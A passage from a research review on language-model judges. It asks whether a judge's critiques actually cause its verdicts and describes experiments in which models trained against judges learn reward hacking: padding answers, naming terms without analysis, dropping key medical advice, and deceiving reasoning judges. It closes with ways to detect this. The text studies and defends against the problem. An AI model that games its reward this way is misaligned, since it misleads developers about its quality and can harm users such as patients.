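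The 14.8-point gain is also measured against an untrained model, and imitating the best judgments, many of which may have come from stronger models, already accounted for 8.9 of those points. Another experiment shows the effect of rewarding reasons more clearly. When the team added the pairs with two correct verdicts to verdict-only training, position-consistent accuracy rose from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. Some of that rise may again be better accuracy, but the only new information in those pairs was which critique was better.

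### Whether the rewarded reasons cause the verdict

A judge that gives the same reasons as a human expert may not have used them. Training can improve the critique, P(*c* | *x*), without making the verdict, P(*v* | *x*, *c*), depend on it. All the reward schemes above would give full marks to a judge that settled on the short sore-throat answer when it first read the prompt, wrote an excellent critique about the pills because such critiques earn a reward, and then gave the verdict it would have given anyway.

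Two side results show that a judge's verdicts can fail to depend on the reasons it writes. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. When Jiao and colleagues removed the penalty for ignoring the two-round format, their judge learned to skip the analysis and give little more than its verdict, yet the 14B model's average accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 83.3%. Much of the written analysis was evidently unnecessary for reaching verdicts, at least once training had made the verdicts good.

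The gains in accuracy from rewarding reasons suggest that critiques do influence verdicts. But better critiques and better verdicts could have a common cause. Training a judge to mention the pills may teach it to notice them while it reads, which would improve both its first impression and its critique.

A test by Sun and colleagues comes closer to answering the question. They changed an important fact in one answer from each of 1,000 pairs, for example by correcting an error, and checked whether the critique changed accordingly. The share of critiques that changed accordingly rose from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen. This shows that the critiques respond to the answers instead of repeating stock phrases, but not that the verdicts respond to the critiques, because the edit could have affected each separately. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not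 establish that the critiques reflect how the judge decides.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, also reward a judge for "faithfulness", but they mean recognizing whether an answer agrees with its source documents. A judge can do this very well and still write reasons that have nothing to do with its verdict.

The resampling method from *Thought Branches* would be a better test, because it changes the critique but not the answers. The judge already writes several critiques of every pair during reinforcement learning, and an experimenter could use those. After cutting any closing sentence that names the winner, the experimenter could compare how often the short sore-throat answer wins when the critique mentions the pills and when it does not.

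Running this test on the same model before training, after training on verdicts alone and after training on reasons would show whether rewarding reasons makes verdicts depend on them more. Even if the effect is large, an author label or a friendly tone that the critique never mentions could still influence the verdict, and only a cue test can detect that.

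## What happens when models are trained against these judges

In an evaluation, a judge scores answers that already exist, but in training its scores also affect what the model writes next. Reinforcement learning makes any kind of answer that scores well more common, including answers that score well only because the judge is wrong.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose a model answers the sore-throat question briefly half the time and pads the same content the other half. Suppose also that the judge scores the padded version 0.1 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the padded version would win 52.5% of comparisons, which an evaluator would hardly notice.

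Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the standard formula for where such training ends up:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.1, the model would pad 73% of its answers. At β = 0.02, the value in the team's own experiment, it would pad 99.3%. Real training usually stops before this limit, but some teams use no penalty at all.

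The model can learn to pad its answers even when padding makes them worse. If padding lowers an answer's true quality by 0.06 points, the judge still scores the padded version 0.04 points higher. At β = 0.02, the model then pads 88% of its answers, so its average score rises by 0.015 while the true quality falls by 0.023.

The experiments below convert scores into advantages in the same way as the training of reasoning judges, and this conversion magnifies small differences further. If four brief answers score 0.85 and four padded ones score 0.86, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0.2 and 0.9. Real differences in quality and random error weaken this effect, but it matters when the answers are about equally good.

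Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers can miss its biases, because training produces answers unlike those in the set. Correcting one bias can also push the model towards another. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward for Llama 3.2 3B, its answers became shorter, but also more overconfident and less accurate on open factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

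The effect of training also depends on how strongly the reward is corrected for bias. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), training with a reward that had no correction for its length bias made answers 35% shorter, while training with a fully corrected reward made them 34% longer. The paper describes such a bias as harmless when the scores are only read, but unsafe when a model is optimized against them.

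Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a judge's scores. They trained Qwen3-4B on the judge's rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise for itself. In six of eight settings, the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. This split began between steps 68 and 478, and it came sooner when the feature already tended to appear in successful answers. In the other two settings, the model did not exploit the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

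Training on instruction following without a bonus raised the model's score on a separate test from 31.7% to 33.3%. When trained with a bonus, it scored between 23.7% and 27.3%. However, a bonus of 0.5 is large, since the team counted any clean score above 0.5 as a success. The experiment shows how a bias can take over training, but it doesn't establish how small a bias could do so.

### Training against reasoning judges

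Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason hold up better in training. They treated gpt-oss-120b as a gold-standard judge, whose scores counted as correct by definition. The experiment had four steps:

1. The gold judge scored answers from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples.
2. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict those scores. The non-reasoning judges learned only the score. The reasoning judges first imitated the gold judge's chain of thought, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's.
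3. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B each trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.
4. Both the training judge and the gold judge scored the trained models on 1,000 new prompts.

The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect, and what happened when models trained against it.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Training judge's scores | Gold judge's scores |
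|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reach or approach the maximum | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics by the gold judge | 89.7 | High | Same pattern |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | High | Same pattern |
| 4B, reasoning, imitates the gold judge | 85.9 | Approach the maximum | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitates the gold judge | 89.3 | Approach the maximum | Keep rising |

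Agreement on the fixed test did not predict these results. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14B non-reasoning judge did, yet models trained against it earned much higher gold scores. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the decline. Rubrics made the non-reasoning judge more accurate but did not stop models from exploiting it.

Liu and colleagues read the outputs of models trained against reasoning judges and found that the models had earned their high gold scores by deceiving the judges rather than by giving better answers. The Llama model did this consistently in the 100 outputs they inspected. Gold scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the models had discovered the exploit.

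The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the Arena-Hard benchmark. The Llama model won 89.6% of comparisons in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. A version trained against a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to counter the exploit, without success.

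At least for the Llama model, most of the reasoning judge's final advantage therefore came from exploitation. Some of the slower early improvement may have been real, but nobody measured how much because the experiment had no human ratings.

One possible explanation is that the reasoning judges copied the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, though the experiment doesn't prove this. A model that learned to deceive a reasoning judge could then deceive the gold judge too. Consistent with this, models trained against reasoning judges that had not imitated the gold judge scored well only with their own judge.

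### Checklists as the reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a separate checklist for each prompt. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, usually from a reference answer, and labeled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. GPT-4o-mini then scored 16 answers per prompt. In the explicit version, it checked each criterion and a program took the weighted sum. In the implicit version, it read the whole checklist and gave one score from 1 to 10.

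The implicit version did best overall. Compared with training on a plain score from 1 to 10, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Another experiment compared several sources of reward on 1,000 HealthBench conversations and used the implicit version for the checklists.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score, no checklist or reference | 23.9% |
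| Overall score against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklist a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Checklist written by people | 34.8% |
| Checklist a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

GPT-4o-mini was also the judge for the HealthBench results, so some of these gains could come from exploiting its errors. The GPQA gain is smaller but more trustworthy, because the questions have known answers. Gunjal and colleagues didn't compare the checklist score with an independent measure during training.

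Several 2026 papers did. The last column of the table gives the point where the independent measure peaked or had clearly fallen while the checklist score kept rising.

| Experiment | Training judge | Independent measure | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine | GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench | Peak at step 200 |
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Peak near step 240 |
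| Yang and colleagues, science | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Peak near step 200 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medicine | Doubao-mini | Physicians' criteria kept out of training | Large fall by step 50 |

The step counts are not directly comparable, because the teams used different models and amounts of data per step.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used both Claude and GPT-4o-mini to grade Qwen3-8B's answers every 20 training steps. In medicine, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

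Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the judge from gaps in the checklist. They took the criteria that the training judge had started marking as met since the previous check, 25 steps earlier, and measured the share that a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

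Using a better judge did not fix the problems with the checklist itself. After training on medicine with gpt-oss-120b, judges with the checklist preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while the same judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the checklist's weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out.

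### When the weighted sum is the problem

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the damage to adding up the criteria. Training raised Qwen3-4B's checklist score in medicine from 26.6 to 32.1 and made its answers four times as long. But its score on the physicians' criteria, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

The researchers also edited answers from the untrained model to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice subtracted only 0.9. A model could therefore leave out the decision a patient needs, add a few medical terms and still get a higher score.

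They then changed how the criteria were combined without changing their wording.

| Reward in medicine | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that count only if all are met | 34.9 |
| One overall score from a judge that reads the whole checklist | 36.7 |

This complicates the case for checklists. Adding up criteria in a fixed way keeps the judge from choosing its own weights in an evaluation, but it also means that a model in training can raise its score by meeting the easy criteria and neglecting the harder ones. QA-LIGN limits this within each dimension by letting one bad grade set the score for the whole dimension.

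None of these rewards brought the score back to the untrained model's 54.1, though that model's cautious answers also met fewer of the checklist criteria. Scores on the independent criteria fell by 11.2 points on science tasks and 7.1 on dialogue but rose by 16.0 on writing, and the researchers don't know why writing improved.

A model can decline from its peak and still be better than it was before training. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on chat checklists. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 61.8% to a peak of 70.8%, then averaged 67.4% late in training.

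### What each remedy leaves open

A model trained against a checklist can exploit whatever the criteria leave out or underweight. Xia and colleagues found that the checklist for a single prompt covered only two to five broad aspects of quality. As the total score rose, the score on criteria about conciseness fell. When they compared answers on each aspect separately and weighted the aspects equally, the average Arena-Hard score late in training rose to 72.5%. Yang and colleagues instead dropped a random half of the criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut raised the score every time. This increased Claude's average score late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science, but did not stop it from declining.

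If the judge has a reference answer, the model might learn to imitate the reference's style or repeat its errors. This is conjecture, because none of these experiments compared the reference-based reward with an independent measure of quality during training. Gunjal and colleagues found that scoring against a reference worked better than scoring without one, but they did not test whether the model had learned to resemble the reference superficially. Training with RefEval also raised benchmark scores, but only AI judges measured the improvement.

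A model trained against a reasoning judge can learn to write text that leads the judge to a wrong conclusion. Liu and colleagues measured this deception but did not establish whether it worked through the judge's written reasoning or despite it. Longer reasoning offered some protection, as models exploited a judge that wrote about 200 tokens of reasoning less severely than one that wrote about 43. Rewarding judges for agreeing with human reasons might make them harder to deceive, but the experiments on such rewards tested only the judges, not models trained against them.

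### Detecting the divergence

Developers cannot tell from the training judge's score that a model is exploiting that judge, because the score keeps rising. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score peaked at or just before the last check, even in runs where the panel's score had peaked much earlier. Developers therefore need a measure that the model is not trained to raise.

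A second judge helps only where its errors differ from those of the judge used in training. Suppose that during training the true quality falls by 0.5 points, a bias that both judges share adds 1.0 point, and a bias of the training judge alone adds another 0.6. The training judge's score then rises by 1.1 and the second judge's by 0.5. The gap between them is a sign that something is wrong, but both scores rise even though quality has fallen. With only the shared bias, both scores would rise by 0.5 and there would be no gap.

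Something similar happened in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The gold judge, which had labeled the data for the training judges, was fooled by the same exploit. GPT-4.1 was also fooled, though it had played no part in the training. OpenAI developed both models, so they may share blind spots. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same model family as the training judge also detected the damage but understated it. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, it passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed, up from about a quarter before training.

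A second judge should also grade some answers without the checklist. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel caught the training judge's errors when it used the same criteria, but it revealed the gaps in those criteria only when it judged without them.

Independent judges can still disagree because their biases differ. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a checklist compared science answers from before and after training. GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model's answer in 90.3% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in only 1.2%. Soumik found that some judge families favor longer answers and others favor shorter ones, so a change in length alone can make two judges disagree.

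Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias cannot make Claude's curve fall, but this holds only if the bias adds the same amount to every answer's score. A constant bias against long answers would lower the curve as answers grew longer. Late in training, every science answer reached the length limit, so such a bias may explain part of the decline. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since Claude was checking specific criteria.

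Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the checklist in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the checklist. In all four runs, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. But the panel used the same checklist, so the method may be little help in detecting problems the checklist leaves out.

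Human ratings are the best safeguard against errors that AI judges share, and a modest sample can reveal a large decline. If people compare answers from training steps 200 and 600 on 200 prompts and prefer the earlier ones 60% of the time, that is almost three standard errors from an even split. But people often prefer longer answers too, and they can miss factual errors outside their expertise. The raters should therefore include experts who check the facts, and some raters should read the outputs without seeing scores.
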